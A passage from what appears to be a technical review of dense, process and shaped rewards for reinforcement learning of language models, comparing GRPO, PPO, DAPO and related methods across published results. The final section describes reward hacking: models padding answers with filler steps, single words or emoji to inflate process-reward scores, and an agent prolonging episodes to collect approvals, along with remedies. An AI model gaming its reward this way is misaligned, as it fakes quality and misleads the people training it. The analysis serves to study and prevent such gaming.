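$$\tilde s_{i,k}=\frac{s_{i,k}-\mathrm{mean}(s)}{\mathrm{std}(s)},\qquad A_{i,k}=\sum_{l\ge k}\tilde s_{i,l}$$

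Suppose response A has two steps that each score 0.9, and response B has three such steps followed by an error that scores 0.1. After normalisation, each sound step scores +0.45 and the error scores −2.24. Each step's credit is the sum of its own normalised score and those of the steps after it, so A's steps receive +0.89 and +0.45, and B's receive −0.89, −1.34, −1.79 and −2.24. B's error thus lowers the credit of every step before it. The formula also favours longer responses when the added steps are sound. In a large group, where one more step hardly changes the average, each additional sound step would add about 0.45 to the credit of the steps before it.

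Comparing each step only with the step at the same position in the other responses removes this incentive:

$$A_{i,k}=\frac{s_{i,k}-\mathrm{mean}_j(s_{j,k})}{\mathrm{std}_j(s_{j,k})}$$

MT-GRPO uses a similar comparison for the turns of an agent's task. The comparison makes sense when position $k$ plays the same role in every response, as it may when an agent always searches first and answers second. In free-form reasoning, however, one response may have finished by its third step while another is still restating the problem. Dividing at every step also risks magnifying differences again.

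A third possibility is to centre the step scores within each response and add them to the ordinary advantage:

$$A_{i,k}=A_i+w\big(s_{i,k}-\mathrm{mean}_l(s_{i,l})\big)$$

With a weight of 0.1, steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 move by +0.02, +0.02 and −0.04. If the steps are equally long, these changes cancel over the response, shifting credit between steps without favouring one response over another. They also provide a signal in tied groups. However, the best step of a very poor response gains credit, and the weakest step of a perfect one loses it. Singh and colleagues tested this kind of term and found little effect at small weights and clear harm at the largest.

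### The process reward already inside GRPO

A step-level signal may be partly redundant, because GRPO produces one of its own whenever two responses begin with the same tokens. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proved this and described the signal exactly. Suppose that responses 1 and 2 share opening A, responses 3 and 4 share opening B, and only response 1 is correct. The responses form a small tree:

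| Part of the tree | Responses | Average outcome | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening A | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | +0.58 |
| – continuation | 1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| – continuation | 2 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Opening B | 3 and 4 | 0 | −0.58 |
| – continuation | 3 | 0 | −0.58 |
| – continuation | 4 | 0 | −0.58 |

GRPO gives the tokens of opening A an advantage of +1.73 in response 1 and −0.58 in response 2. Because these are the same tokens after the same text, their gradients are identical and only the sum of the two advantages matters. That sum is 1.15, the same as if a process reward model had scored the opening at 0.5 and so given it an advantage of 0.58 in each response. The score of 0.5 is a Monte Carlo estimate, the average outcome of the sampled responses that continue from the opening. The general proof is the same calculation for any number of responses.

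The proof requires every token to have equal weight in the loss, as in DAPO. Original GRPO averages over each response first, which gives a shared token less weight in a longer response. The proof also requires that the model be updated only once per batch, so that clipping never applies. It does not require a verifiable reward. With preference scores, a shared opening would receive the average score of the responses that contain it.

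The value of this hidden signal depends on how much text the responses share. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics and found that at least two responses shared an opening in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses, and in all 1,100 groups of 36. But this count includes any overlap, even a single first word. The share of each response that overlapped with another grew sharply as validation accuracy levelled off, so the finer credit comes mostly when the model has little left to learn from it. Two solutions that make the same argument in different words don't count as overlapping. The signal also doesn't help in a tied group, since every opening has the same average outcome.

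Sullivan and Koller argue that GRPO gives shared openings too much weight, because an opening that appears in three responses enters the update three times. In their example, three of six responses share an opening and score 1, 0 and 0, and the other three score 0.5 each. The opening's average score of 0.33 is below the group's 0.42, so GRPO counts it three times in making it less likely, even though the best response begins with it. Their correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of responses that share the text up to and including that token.

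The policy gradient is an average over sampled text, so an opening that the model writes often should carry more weight than a rare one. The correction divides by the count, which gives up this weighting in exchange for more exploration. It adds about ten seconds of computation to a whole training run.

Across five mathematics benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 57.4% with λ-GRPO and 53.9% with GRPO when training included a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the scores were 55.8% and 48.4%, but this gap overstates the benefit of λ-GRPO because GRPO had fallen below the untrained model's 51.8%. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model gained 1.6 points without the penalty and lost 0.2 with it. On average, λ-GRPO reached its best validation accuracy in less than half as many steps as GRPO. Sullivan and Koller suggest that such results reduce the need for an explicit process reward.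 This is plausible when responses overlap heavily and outcomes vary, but not for tied groups.

### Keeping process scores from rewarding wrong answers

A process reward model can give high scores to tidy reasoning that reaches a wrong answer. The simplest way to combine the two rewards, adding the average step score to the outcome reward and then normalising, did worse than GRPO on all three of Liu and colleagues' models, by 1.4 to 3.1 points. Two methods from 2026 limit how much reward a wrong answer can get from its steps.

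PROGRS, from Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, normalises the outcome reward alone and then adds a process score that it centres only among the wrong responses:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}+w\,\tilde S_i,\qquad \tilde S_i=\begin{cases}S_i & \text{if correct}\\ S_i-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{wrong}}(S) & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

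In one of the paper's examples, a model had to maximise an expression in four variables, assumed that all four were equal, and derived a neat but wrong answer of 3/4. The response's process score was 0.736, and the wrong responses in its group averaged 0.643, so it kept a bonus of only 0.093 before weighting. PROGRS does not divide the process scores by their standard deviation, so small differences are not amplified. Each process score is an average over windows of three steps, reduced where the step scores within a window fluctuate.

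This centring changes the objective, although the paper argues that it reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. The expected gradient would stay the same if the method subtracted a constant from every response, but subtracting a constant $\mu$ from only the wrong ones has the same expected effect as adding $\mu$ to the correct ones. In these runs, the average process score of wrong responses was about 0.56, so centring widened the gap between right and wrong responses by roughly 0.56 times the weight, a change most practitioners would want.

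The main experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the hardest problems in the MATH training set, using a frozen 7-billion-parameter process reward model. On the MATH-500 test, PROGRS solved 74.9% of problems with eight responses per prompt, while DAPO solved 68.4% with eight and 69.7% with sixteen. Without the centring, PROGRS's accuracy fell to 67.8%, below both DAPO runs, and without the adjustment for jumpy scores it fell to 71.8%. With four responses per prompt, PROGRS reached 74.1%, but centring on the mean of the whole group, which does not change the expected direction of the update, gave 63.8%. This fits the view that much of the benefit comes from the wider gap between right and wrong responses.

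PROGRS's advantage was less consistent in other comparisons. The paper reports that PROGRS beat every alternative way of using the process scores on all six benchmarks, but centring on the whole group did better on AIME 2024 (13.3% to 10.7%) and slightly better on AMC 2023. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS led on MATH-500 and two other tests, but one of the DAPO baselines beat it on AMC 2023 by 66.0% to 57.0%. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues acknowledge that their efficiency figures leave out much of the computation needed to run the process reward model, which is over four times the size of the smaller model they trained.

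*Save the Good Prefix* discards most of what a process reward model produces and keeps only the location of the first error. Liu and colleagues argue that benchmarks for such models test exactly this ability, whereas nobody can say whether a particular step deserves 0.6 or 0.7. Their method, VPPO, works as follows:

1. Ask the model to number its steps, and score each step of every wrong response.
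2. Treat the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first error. The steps before it form the good prefix.
3. Give tokens in the good prefix a value of 0.5, tokens in correct responses a value of 1, and all other tokens 0.
4. Average the values within each response, average those results over the group, and subtract the outcome from every token's value.

For a group of four in which the good prefix makes up half of each wrong response, the advantages are:

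| Correct responses | Tokens in correct responses | Good prefix | Rest of wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | – | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 of 4 | +0.56 | +0.06 | −0.44 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.19 | −0.31 | −0.81 |

When every response in a group fails, the model now learns to keep the sound beginnings and change what follows. But when most responses succeed, even a sound beginning gets a negative advantage. One variant raises these negative advantages to zero, which improved the instruction-tuned model's score by 0.8 points but lowered the two base models' scores by 0.7 and 0.8.

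Wrong responses usually contain some reasoning worth keeping. In a sample of 3,000 wrong responses, 88% had at least one sound step before the first error, and these steps, the good prefix, made up 34% of the reasoning on average. On 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, all 32 of the model's attempts failed, but at least one continuation from a good prefix succeeded. This is weaker evidence that the prefixes help than it appears, because each of those problems had up to 32 prefixes with 32 continuations each. A fair control would have given the model about a thousand fresh attempts at each problem.

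VPPO averaged 35.4, 38.0 and 44.8 on the three models, compared with GRPO's 33.7, 36.6 and 42.9. Each update took about 1.1 times as long as GRPO's. The share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts also rose by 2.5 to 6.6 points, so VPPO improved the averages without reducing variety. Performance was stable for prefix values from 0.3 to 0.7, but fell below GRPO's at 0.9.

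The first version rewarded every token before the first error, so the model learned to split its work into many tiny steps, leaving less text in the step with the mistake. Liu and colleagues then stopped rewarding the last tokens before the first error, excluding as many as the prompt contained. After this change, the number of steps stayed steady, and average accuracy on the smaller base model rose from 34.4 to 35.4.

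The paper also proves that in a simple tree of choices with one correct path, the number of samples needed to learn grows exponentially with the tree's depth when learning from outcomes alone, but about linearly when learning with prefix rewards. The proof assumes a detector that never classifies a dead end as progress. Real detectors do make this error, so the experiments are a better guide to the size of the benefit.

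Neither method applies directly to preference rewards. PROGRS requires knowing which responses are wrong, and VPPO requires a first error, but a reply that is less helpful than another may not be wrong or contain an error. A practitioner could label the lower-scoring half of a group wrong, but responses with scores near the cutoff would then be labeled right or wrong by chance.

### Measuring progress, in text and in images

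A cheaper relative of the Monte-Carlo reward comes from Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*. They cut each solution into segments at points where the model is very uncertain about the next token. At each cut they make the model answer at once, in at most 16 tokens, and take the share of correct answers as the potential $\Phi$. Segment $k$ then receives

$$A_k=R+\alpha\big(\gamma_k\,\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big)$$

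where $R$ is the outcome reward, $\alpha=0.3$, and $\gamma_k$ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. A final adjustment gives more of the segment's credit to tokens about which the model was uncertain.

The guarantee of potential-based shaping does not apply here, because each segment receives only its own change in potential and the discount varies with length. Ai and colleagues instead prove that with $\alpha$ below 0.5, the summed reward of a correct solution always exceeds that of a wrong one. The potential measures only whether the model can answer now, which is narrower than what the Monte-Carlo reward measures, so it may stay at zero for many segments of a long proof even when the plan is sound.

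On five mathematics benchmarks SHAPE raised accuracy over GRPO by 2.6 to 3.8 points for three models and shortened solutions by 23% to 32%:

| Model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

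MRT, an earlier method, rewards each segment for the gap between the final outcome and the current potential. It has no length penalty, yet it achieved more than half of SHAPE's reduction in length on every model. SHAPE's length penalty is small. Even for a long segment that ends with certain success, it is only $0.3\times0.1=0.03$, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Training SHAPE with eight segments took 1.17 times as long as with one, but the one-segment baseline is not ordinary GRPO, so this figure does not show the full training time that SHAPE adds. Ai and colleagues restrict SHAPE to tasks with definite answers, because a forced 16-token answer has no obvious equivalent when the reward is for good writing.

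The clearest successes with learned human preferences come from image generators. A flow-matching generator turns random noise into a picture in a fixed number of steps, ten in these experiments. Flow-GRPO, the usual baseline, scores the finished picture and gives every step the same advantage. In *DenseGRPO*, Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead complete the picture from each intermediate state without adding randomness, and score each completion with an ordinary reward model. They reward each step by the change in score, then normalise these rewards at each step across a group of 24 pictures, using the formula given above for steps at the same position.

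DenseGRPO raised the score on PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images, from 21.72 to 24.64, while Flow-GRPO raised it to 23.31. Part of the gain came from tuning how much randomness each step receives, but the dense reward beat Flow-GRPO even without that tuning. Three other measures of quality or preference that were not part of the reward also rose, one only slightly, while a fourth, of technical image quality, fell from 4.22 to 4.06.

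Whether the dense reward helped depended on how accurate the intermediate scores were. When Deng and colleagues completed each picture in a single crude step, the reward model scored images unlike those it was trained on, and the results were worse than with the sparse reward. Full completion took 19 GPU-hours for 20 updates instead of 11, but still gave better results for equal training time. Scoring unfinished text, as RED does, carries a similar risk.

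Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, point out that a step may matter mainly through its effect on later steps. Their method, TP-GRPO, uses the same differences in score but looks for turning points, where the score stops moving against the overall trend and starts moving with it. It rewards such a step with the whole change in score from that point to the finished picture, instead of the step's own change alone. The two versions of TP-GRPO scored 24.73 and 24.67 on PickScore, against 24.02 for Flow-GRPO, and the method stayed ahead at equal training time. Flow-GRPO scored 0.71 higher here than in Deng and colleagues' experiments, a difference as large as the larger of TP-GRPO's two gains, so the results of the two papers cannot be ranked against each other.

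Text would probably not benefit as much. An image generator can finish a picture deterministically, so one completion gives a repeatable score, which Tong and colleagues use to approximate the average over random completions. Completions sampled from a language model vary so much that each estimate needs several. The image completions are also finished pictures, which the reward model was trained to judge. The fourth of ten denoising steps is the same stage in every picture, so it makes sense to compare that step across the group. The nearest equivalent in text is probably an agent's task with a few turns in a fixed order, where the software can return to an earlier state and try again.

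## Whether shaping helps one algorithm more than another

PPO and GRPO have different weaknesses, so the same dense reward might help one more than the other. Testing this takes at least four results, because each algorithm has to run with the dense reward and without it. The quantity to measure is the difference between the two gains, which statisticians call an interaction:

$$I=(\text{PPO}_{\text{dense}}-\text{PPO}_{\text{plain}})-(\text{GRPO}_{\text{dense}}-\text{GRPO}_{\text{plain}})$$

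A study that runs both algorithms only with the dense reward can compare their performance, but it can't show which one the reward helped more.

### A learned bonus for PPO, GRPO and DAPO

The comparison closest to ordinary RLHF comes from Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The method, MeRLa, adds a learned bonus $\Phi$ to the reward model's score:

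$$\hat r(x,y)=r(x,y)+0.3\,\Phi(x,y)$$

A two-layer neural network computes the bonus from an embedding of the prompt, an embedding of the response, and the difference between the two. The embeddings come from a frozen copy of the reference model, so the bonus for a given text stays the same throughout training. When they came from the policy being trained instead, the final win rate fell from 90.8% to 87.1%.

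The network learns from 64 auxiliary tasks before reinforcement learning begins, using the sum of three losses:

- The task loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on the combined reward.
- The entropy loss, with a weight of 0.05, favours a wide spread of scores so that the bonus does not become a constant.
- The conservation loss, with a weight of 0.1, penalises the squared distance between the bonus and the nearest function of potential-based form.

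Chu trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with a reward model fitted to UltraFeedback, a set of AI-labelled preferences. The main runs used GRPO with eight responses per prompt. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, averaged over three runs. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the share of remaining losses that the bonus turned into wins.

| Algorithm and base reward | Without MeRLa | With MeRLa | Gain | Share of losses removed |
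|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard reward model | 78.6 | 85.2 | 6.6 | 31% |
| GRPO, standard reward model | 84.3 | 90.8 | 6.5 | 41% |
| DAPO, standard reward model | 86.9 | 90.8 | 3.9 | 30% |
| GRPO, process reward model | 87.1 | 91.3 | 4.2 | 33% |
| GRPO, five reward models for separate qualities | 88.5 | 92.0 | 3.5 | 30% |

PPO and GRPO gained almost the same number of points from shaping, so there is no sign that it helps one more than the other. DAPO gained less because, according to Chu, its dynamic sampling already eases the reward sparsity that the bonus is meant to relieve.

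### Why DAPO may have gained less

Dynamic sampling is an unlikely cause here, because learned preference scores seldom tie and it should have had almost nothing to discard.

According to *Learning from Hard Prompts*, DAPO differs from GRPO in three ways besides dynamic sampling. It lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise further before clipping, averages the loss over all tokens together, and adds a penalty for overlong responses, which is itself a form of reward shaping. No run in Chu's paper changes only dynamic sampling, so any of the four changes could account for the smaller gain.

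DAPO's high starting score could also explain its smaller gain. GRPO with the process reward model started at a similar score (87.1, against 86.9 for DAPO) and gained a similar amount (4.2 points, against 3.9), even though it did not use dynamic sampling. GRPO and DAPO also both finished at 90.8 with the standard reward model, which suggests that this reward model could not raise scores much further. Higher scores were possible on the benchmark, since the run with five reward models reached 92.0.

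PPO's gain exceeded DAPO's by 2.7 points. The uncertainty of that difference combines the errors of four win rates, which the paper gives as ±0.9 and ±0.6 for PPO and ±0.5 and ±0.4 for DAPO:

$$\sqrt{0.9^2+0.6^2+0.5^2+0.4^2}\approx 1.26$$

Chu does not define the ± sign, and the strength of the evidence depends on what it means. The intervals below account for having only three runs per result.

| Meaning of ± | 95% interval for the 2.7-point difference |
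|---|---|
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.0 |
| Standard deviation of the three runs | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| Standard error of the average | −0.4 to 5.8 |

The paper also states that its 95% intervals stay within 1.2 points, which fits the first two readings better than the third. But it reports errors inconsistently, giving the same PPO result ±0.6 in one table and ±0.9 in another.

Even if the 2.7-point difference is more than chance, it depends on the scale used to measure the benefit. MeRLa turned 31% of PPO's remaining losses into wins, 30% of DAPO's and 41% of GRPO's. On that measure, PPO and DAPO benefited about equally, and GRPO benefited more.

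The absolute scores are a larger reason for doubt. Chu reports a win rate of 61.0% for the model before any of this training. In Yin and colleagues' experiments with segment rewards, models based on Llama 3 8B won only 21% to 25% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, even after PPO. Different starting checkpoints could explain a few points, but are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 35. Chu's evaluation probably used an easier opponent or a different procedure, and until someone reproduces it, the differences between the rows in Chu's table are weak evidence.

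### Whether the bonus can be exact shaping

Chu also claims that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged because the bonus can be written as a sum of changes in a potential. Without discounting, that sum is the potential of the finished response minus the potential of the prompt. The proof assumes that neither depends on the policy, but the policy chooses the finished response. The claim holds only if every finished response has a potential of zero, which MeRLa does not require.

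If the condition held, every response to a prompt would get the same bonus, which would cancel in GRPO. The bonus would also cancel in the task loss, which depends only on the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so the network could learn nothing from its main training signal. If the condition does not hold, any bonus on a finished response fits the formula, so the low conservation loss that Chu reports (0.0034) is not evidence that the bonus preserved the ranking of responses.

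MeRLa's gain with GRPO must therefore come from changing which responses score best. The network is in effect a second reward model, trained on additional tasks, that still gives one number per response. The paper's comparison of algorithms mostly measures which one benefits more from a different reward. A useful control would improve the original reward model with the same preference data.

### Separating extra information from earlier payment

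*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of rewarding a multi-turn agent. The first gives only an outcome reward. The second adds rewards for intermediate turns but gives all the rewards as one sum at the end. The third gives each intermediate reward at the turn that earned it. In principle, the second method adds information to the first, and the third differs from the second only in when the rewards arrive.

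A 7-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO to answer trivia questions in exactly two turns, a Wikipedia search and then an answer. The search turn earned a reward of 0.2 for a valid tool call and 0.5 if the results contained the correct answer. All these rewards came from automatic checks.

| Training | Exact match |
|---|---|
| None, base model | 0.05 |
| None, instruction-tuned model | 0.16 |
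| GRPO, outcome only | 0 |
| GRPO, merged rewards | 0.33 |
| GRPO, rewards per turn (MT-GRPO) | 0.50 |

The run with only the outcome reward collapsed. Its model ended up worse than the untrained models and no longer made valid tool calls. The rise from 0 to 0.33 therefore shows that intermediate rewards prevented a collapse, but it is weak evidence of how much they would improve a stable run.

MT-GRPO standardises the search rewards and the outcome rewards separately. The answer turn receives only the outcome advantage, while the search turn receives its own advantage plus the discounted outcome advantage. The table shows a simplified group of four with no discount, in which a successful search gets a reward of 0.7, an unsuccessful one 0.2 and a correct answer 1.

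| Response | Merged: both turns | MT-GRPO: search turn | MT-GRPO: answer turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good search, right answer | +1.63 | +2.73 | +1.73 |
| Good search, wrong answer | 0 | +0.42 | −0.58 |
| Poor search, wrong answer | −0.82 | −1.58 | −0.58 |
| Poor search, wrong answer | −0.82 | −1.58 | −0.58 |

For the second response, merging the rewards makes the good search and the wrong answer cancel out, so the model learns nothing from either. MT-GRPO instead encourages the search and discourages the answer. However, it differs from the merged version in both timing and normalisation, so part of the rise from 0.33 to 0.50 may come from standardising the two rewards separately. Giving every token the sum of the two separate advantages would test this.

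MT-GRPO becomes impractical in longer tasks because it compares actions taken from the same state. The first searches all start from the same question, so comparing them takes only the usual $G$ responses. The histories then differ, so comparing second actions fairly takes $G$ samples from each of the $G$ histories, or $G^2$ responses. Each further intermediate turn multiplies the number by $G$ again. The last turn needs no extra branches because the outcome comparison uses the finished responses, so a task with $K$ turns needs $G^{K-1}$ responses. Wei and colleagues used $G=21$, which gives 21 responses for two turns, 441 for three and 9,261 for four. The method also requires every response to have the same number of turns. Comparing turns by position across different histories would avoid the branching, but it would compare a second search that follows a good first search with one that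 follows a bad first search.

### The same comparison with PPO

PPO needs no branching, since its critic provides the baseline for each state. Wei and colleagues trained search agents with up to four turns and tested them on seven question sets. Average exact match was 0.432 with the outcome reward alone and 0.447 with a reward for each turn.

The result for merged rewards is less useful. Its reported average is 0.429, but the seven scores in the same row average 0.419. Wei and colleagues also took that row from an earlier study, which checked automatically whether a search had found the answer. Their own per-turn rewards came from a 120-billion-parameter judge model that was given the correct answer and also scored formatting and the number of searches. The comparison therefore changes both the content and the timing of the reward. Better formatting may also explain part of the gain over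 the outcome reward, since the share of correctly formatted responses rose from 0.895 to 0.999.

In theory, changing only the timing of rewards should not help much in this set-up. The search agents used $\lambda=1$. With that setting, if a turn's reward depends only on the text so far, moving it to the end leaves PPO's average update unchanged and only adds noise to the credit assigned to later tokens. A critic that has learned to recognise a successful search can remove much of that noise.

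How the algorithm passes credit between turns can matter more. Wei and colleagues found that per-turn rewards helped PPO when it trained on whole episodes but hurt it when it trained on each turn as a separate example. In the second case, the average score fell from 0.335 with the outcome reward to 0.293 with per-turn rewards, and the model often earned high intermediate rewards while answering fewer questions correctly.

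Their second task, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, comes closer to a fair test of interaction. They trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model for 300 steps on puzzles with one box and at most three turns.

| Success rate | Outcome only | Merged rewards | Rewards per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 7.8% | 25.8% | – |
| PPO | 38.3% | 50.8% | 65.6% |

Adding the merged rewards raised GRPO's success rate by 18.0 percentage points and PPO's by 12.5. All five rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests a test of 128 puzzles. At that size, the 5.5-point difference between the gains has a standard error of nearly 8 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Moving PPO's rewards to the individual turns raised its success rate by another 14.8 points, but there is no matching run for GRPO.

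The extra reward in this task was also less informative than it sounds, because the agent earned 1 point for each box on a target, and with a single box it earns that point only by solving the puzzle. The rest was mostly 0.5 points per turn for the correct format and a small penalty for each unfinished step.

### Gains that change from model to model

*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), the earlier study behind the merged results, has a more complete design. It trained six models with both PPO and GRPO, each with and without a reward for correct format. With this reward, a wrong answer in the correct format earned 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the model's size, instead of 0. The table shows the change in average exact match, in percentage points.

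| Starting model | PPO's gain | GRPO's gain | PPO's gain minus GRPO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | +8.6 | +7.0 | +1.6 |
| 3B instruction-tuned | +0.9 | −1.7 | +2.6 |
| 7B base | +0.3 | +7.0 | −6.7 |
| 7B instruction-tuned | −1.5 | −1.8 | +0.3 |
| 14B base | −2.0 | +2.9 | −4.9 |
| 14B instruction-tuned | +2.3 | +2.5 | −0.2 |

The format reward helped GRPO more with three of the six models and PPO more with the other three. On average, GRPO's gain was 1.2 points larger, with a standard error of 1.5 across models, so these results do not show a general advantage for either algorithm. Researchers who tested only the 7B base model would have concluded that the format reward mattered for GRPO and hardly at all for PPO. With only the smaller instruction-tuned model, they would have found a larger gain for PPO.

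The two largest differences in GRPO's favour both came from base models, which are worse at following a required format. A format reward can separate responses in a group where every answer is wrong, which might help GRPO with these models. But with the 3B base model, PPO gained slightly more than GRPO.

Jin and colleagues then added a reward of 0.1 for cases where the model answered wrongly but its searches had found the right answer. With PPO, this lowered the 3B base model's score by 4.9 points and the 7B base model's by 1.5. With GRPO, it raised the 3B model's score by 0.3 points and lowered the 7B model's by 1.0. They suggest that the outcome reward already teaches the model to search well, since a good search makes a correct answer more likely. They studied the weights of both rewards in detail only with PPO on the 7B base model, so other weights might have suited GRPO better.

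### One shaped reward for two algorithms

Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026, *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*) trained models to call software tools in the user's language. If a user asks in Spanish to add gluten-free bread to an order, for example, the model should put the Spanish words into the call. Their most detailed reward first checks whether the model chose the right tool and filled in every required argument, then scores the language of each argument. With this reward, 66.9% of calls were fully correct after GRPO training and 58.4% after PPO training.

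GRPO's 8.5-point lead over PPO does not measure the benefit of shaping, because neither figure has a matching run with a sparse reward. The lead might have been the same without shaping. The team also varied the reward for GRPO, which got 43.3% of calls right with a sparse reward, 51.0% with a stepwise one and 55.3% with the most detailed one. The team did not run this test for PPO, so PPO's gain from shaping is unknown.

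The baseline scores also differ between tables. GRPO with the detailed reward scores 66.9% in one table and 55.3% in four others, while PPO scores 58.4% in two tables and 45.4% in a third. An appendix table lists PPO at 58.4% and GRPO at 55.3%, which reverses their order and puts PPO ahead. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 67.4% at its best checkpoint.

One of the team's experiments did change the reward under both algorithms. It tripled the reward on the tokens that make up argument values.

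| Fully correct calls | Ordinary weight | Triple weight |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.3% | 55.9% |
| PPO | 45.4% | 25.9% |

This interaction is large, but tripling an existing reward adds no information, so the interaction concerns how the algorithms handle a weight on certain tokens. Chauhan and colleagues attribute it to PPO's normalisation across the whole batch. PPO also adds up the rewards of later tokens, which could explain it instead. If every token carries the response's reward, a higher weight on argument tokens gives a correct call with long arguments a larger total reward than one with short arguments. Reducing the weight on the other tokens to keep each response's total constant would distinguish the two explanations.

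### An experiment that would measure the interaction

A direct test needs to compare the original reward with the dense one under PPO, GRPO without dynamic sampling, and GRPO with dynamic sampling, which makes six conditions. DAPO's other three changes should be in both versions of GRPO or in neither. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* switched dynamic sampling on and off, but did not combine this with a change from a sparse to a dense reward.

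The experimenter also has to decide which reward to filter on. Suppose every response in a group is wrong but their process scores differ. If dynamic sampling checks only the outcome reward, it discards the group before the process score can break the tie. If it checks the combined reward, it keeps the group and discards few others. In both cases, shaping and dynamic sampling overlap because of how the software combines them, so a smaller gain from shaping would not by itself show that dynamic sampling had supplied the same information. Running both versions of the filter would show how much the choice matters.

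The whole experiment should run once with a verifiable reward and once with a learned preference score. With the preference score, dynamic sampling should make almost no difference. If turning it on still shrinks the gain from shaping, something else in the implementation is responsible.

Each condition needs its own learning rate and, if it uses a dense reward, its own weight on that reward, with equal tuning across conditions. Singh and colleagues measured gains that appeared early in training, but found that doubling plain GRPO's initial learning rate brought it within half a point of them. Using a single learning rate for all six conditions could create a false interaction between shaping and algorithm.

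Comparing the six conditions after the same number of updates would favour dynamic sampling. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that published results usually count learning steps, and that the number of sampling steps may be five times as high. The conditions should therefore be compared after the same number of generated tokens, including those from a judge or sampled continuations.

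The final test should use a measure that was not part of any reward, on tasks where even the best condition scores well below perfect. The experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the results, because in Chu's data PPO and DAPO differ clearly in percentage points but hardly at all in the share of losses removed.

An interaction also takes more runs to detect than a single gain. If each condition has $n$ runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two gains has a standard error of

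$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

If the standard deviation is one point, detecting a two-point interaction with 80% probability takes about eight runs per condition, or 48 in all for one type of reward. Detecting a one-point interaction takes about 32 runs per condition, or 192 in all.

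## Recognising and preventing reward hacking

A dense reward gives a model more ways to raise its score without writing better responses. Most documented cases of this come from mathematics and agent tasks, where an automatic check exposes the gap between reward and quality. A learned preference reward has no such check, so the gap can grow unnoticed.

### Why dense rewards are easier to exploit

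A model receives an outcome reward once, for the finished response. With a process reward, it also receives reward for intermediate behaviour, such as writing a step that reads well, even if that step brings the answer no closer. The model can then collect more reward by writing more such steps. Scoring errors also add up across steps. If a PRM scores each step 0.05 too high on average, the total for a 40-step response is 2 points too high.

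Suppose a PRM scores each step from 0 to 1, the algorithm adds up the scores, and a correct answer earns 1 more. A correct solution with four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 gets a total of 4.5. Inserting the sentence "Let us think about this carefully" before the last step leaves the solution correct. The PRM gives the sentence 0.6 because it contains no error, so the total rises to 5.1. A wrong solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 gets 7.9 with ten such sentences added, which is more than either correct solution.

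Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw this happen when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with PPO. The model learned to write long strings of short steps, such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98. Eventually the steps became single words and emoji. One of these responses earned 146.42, although no step could earn more than 1 and a correct answer earned only 5. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 24.9% before this training, 30.6% after training on correctness alone, and 11.2% after one pass through the data with the process reward added. The phone-interface agent that prolonged its episodes to collect more approvals exploited its step rewards in much the same way.

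### Clipping, differencing and taking the minimum

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. Write $s_k$ for the PRM's score of step $k$ out of $K$. Clipping subtracts a threshold $\eta$ and removes anything positive, so that a good step earns nothing and only a bad one loses reward:

$$r_k=\min(s_k-\eta,\,0)$$

Differencing pays each step its own score minus the next step's:

$$r_k=\begin{cases}s_k-s_{k+1} & \text{if } k<K-1\\ s_{K-1} & \text{if } k=K-1\\ 0 & \text{if } k=K\end{cases}$$

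These rewards add up to $s_1$, the score of the first step, however many steps follow.

In 2025, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, in *Stop Summation*, proposed a third remedy, called PURE, which values a solution by its worst step. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the process return from step $k$ is

$$G_k=\begin{cases}s_w & \text{if } k\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } k>w\end{cases}$$

The table applies the three remedies to the example, with $\eta=0.7$ and the reward for a correct answer included.

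| Response | Sum | Clipping | Differencing | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, four steps | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
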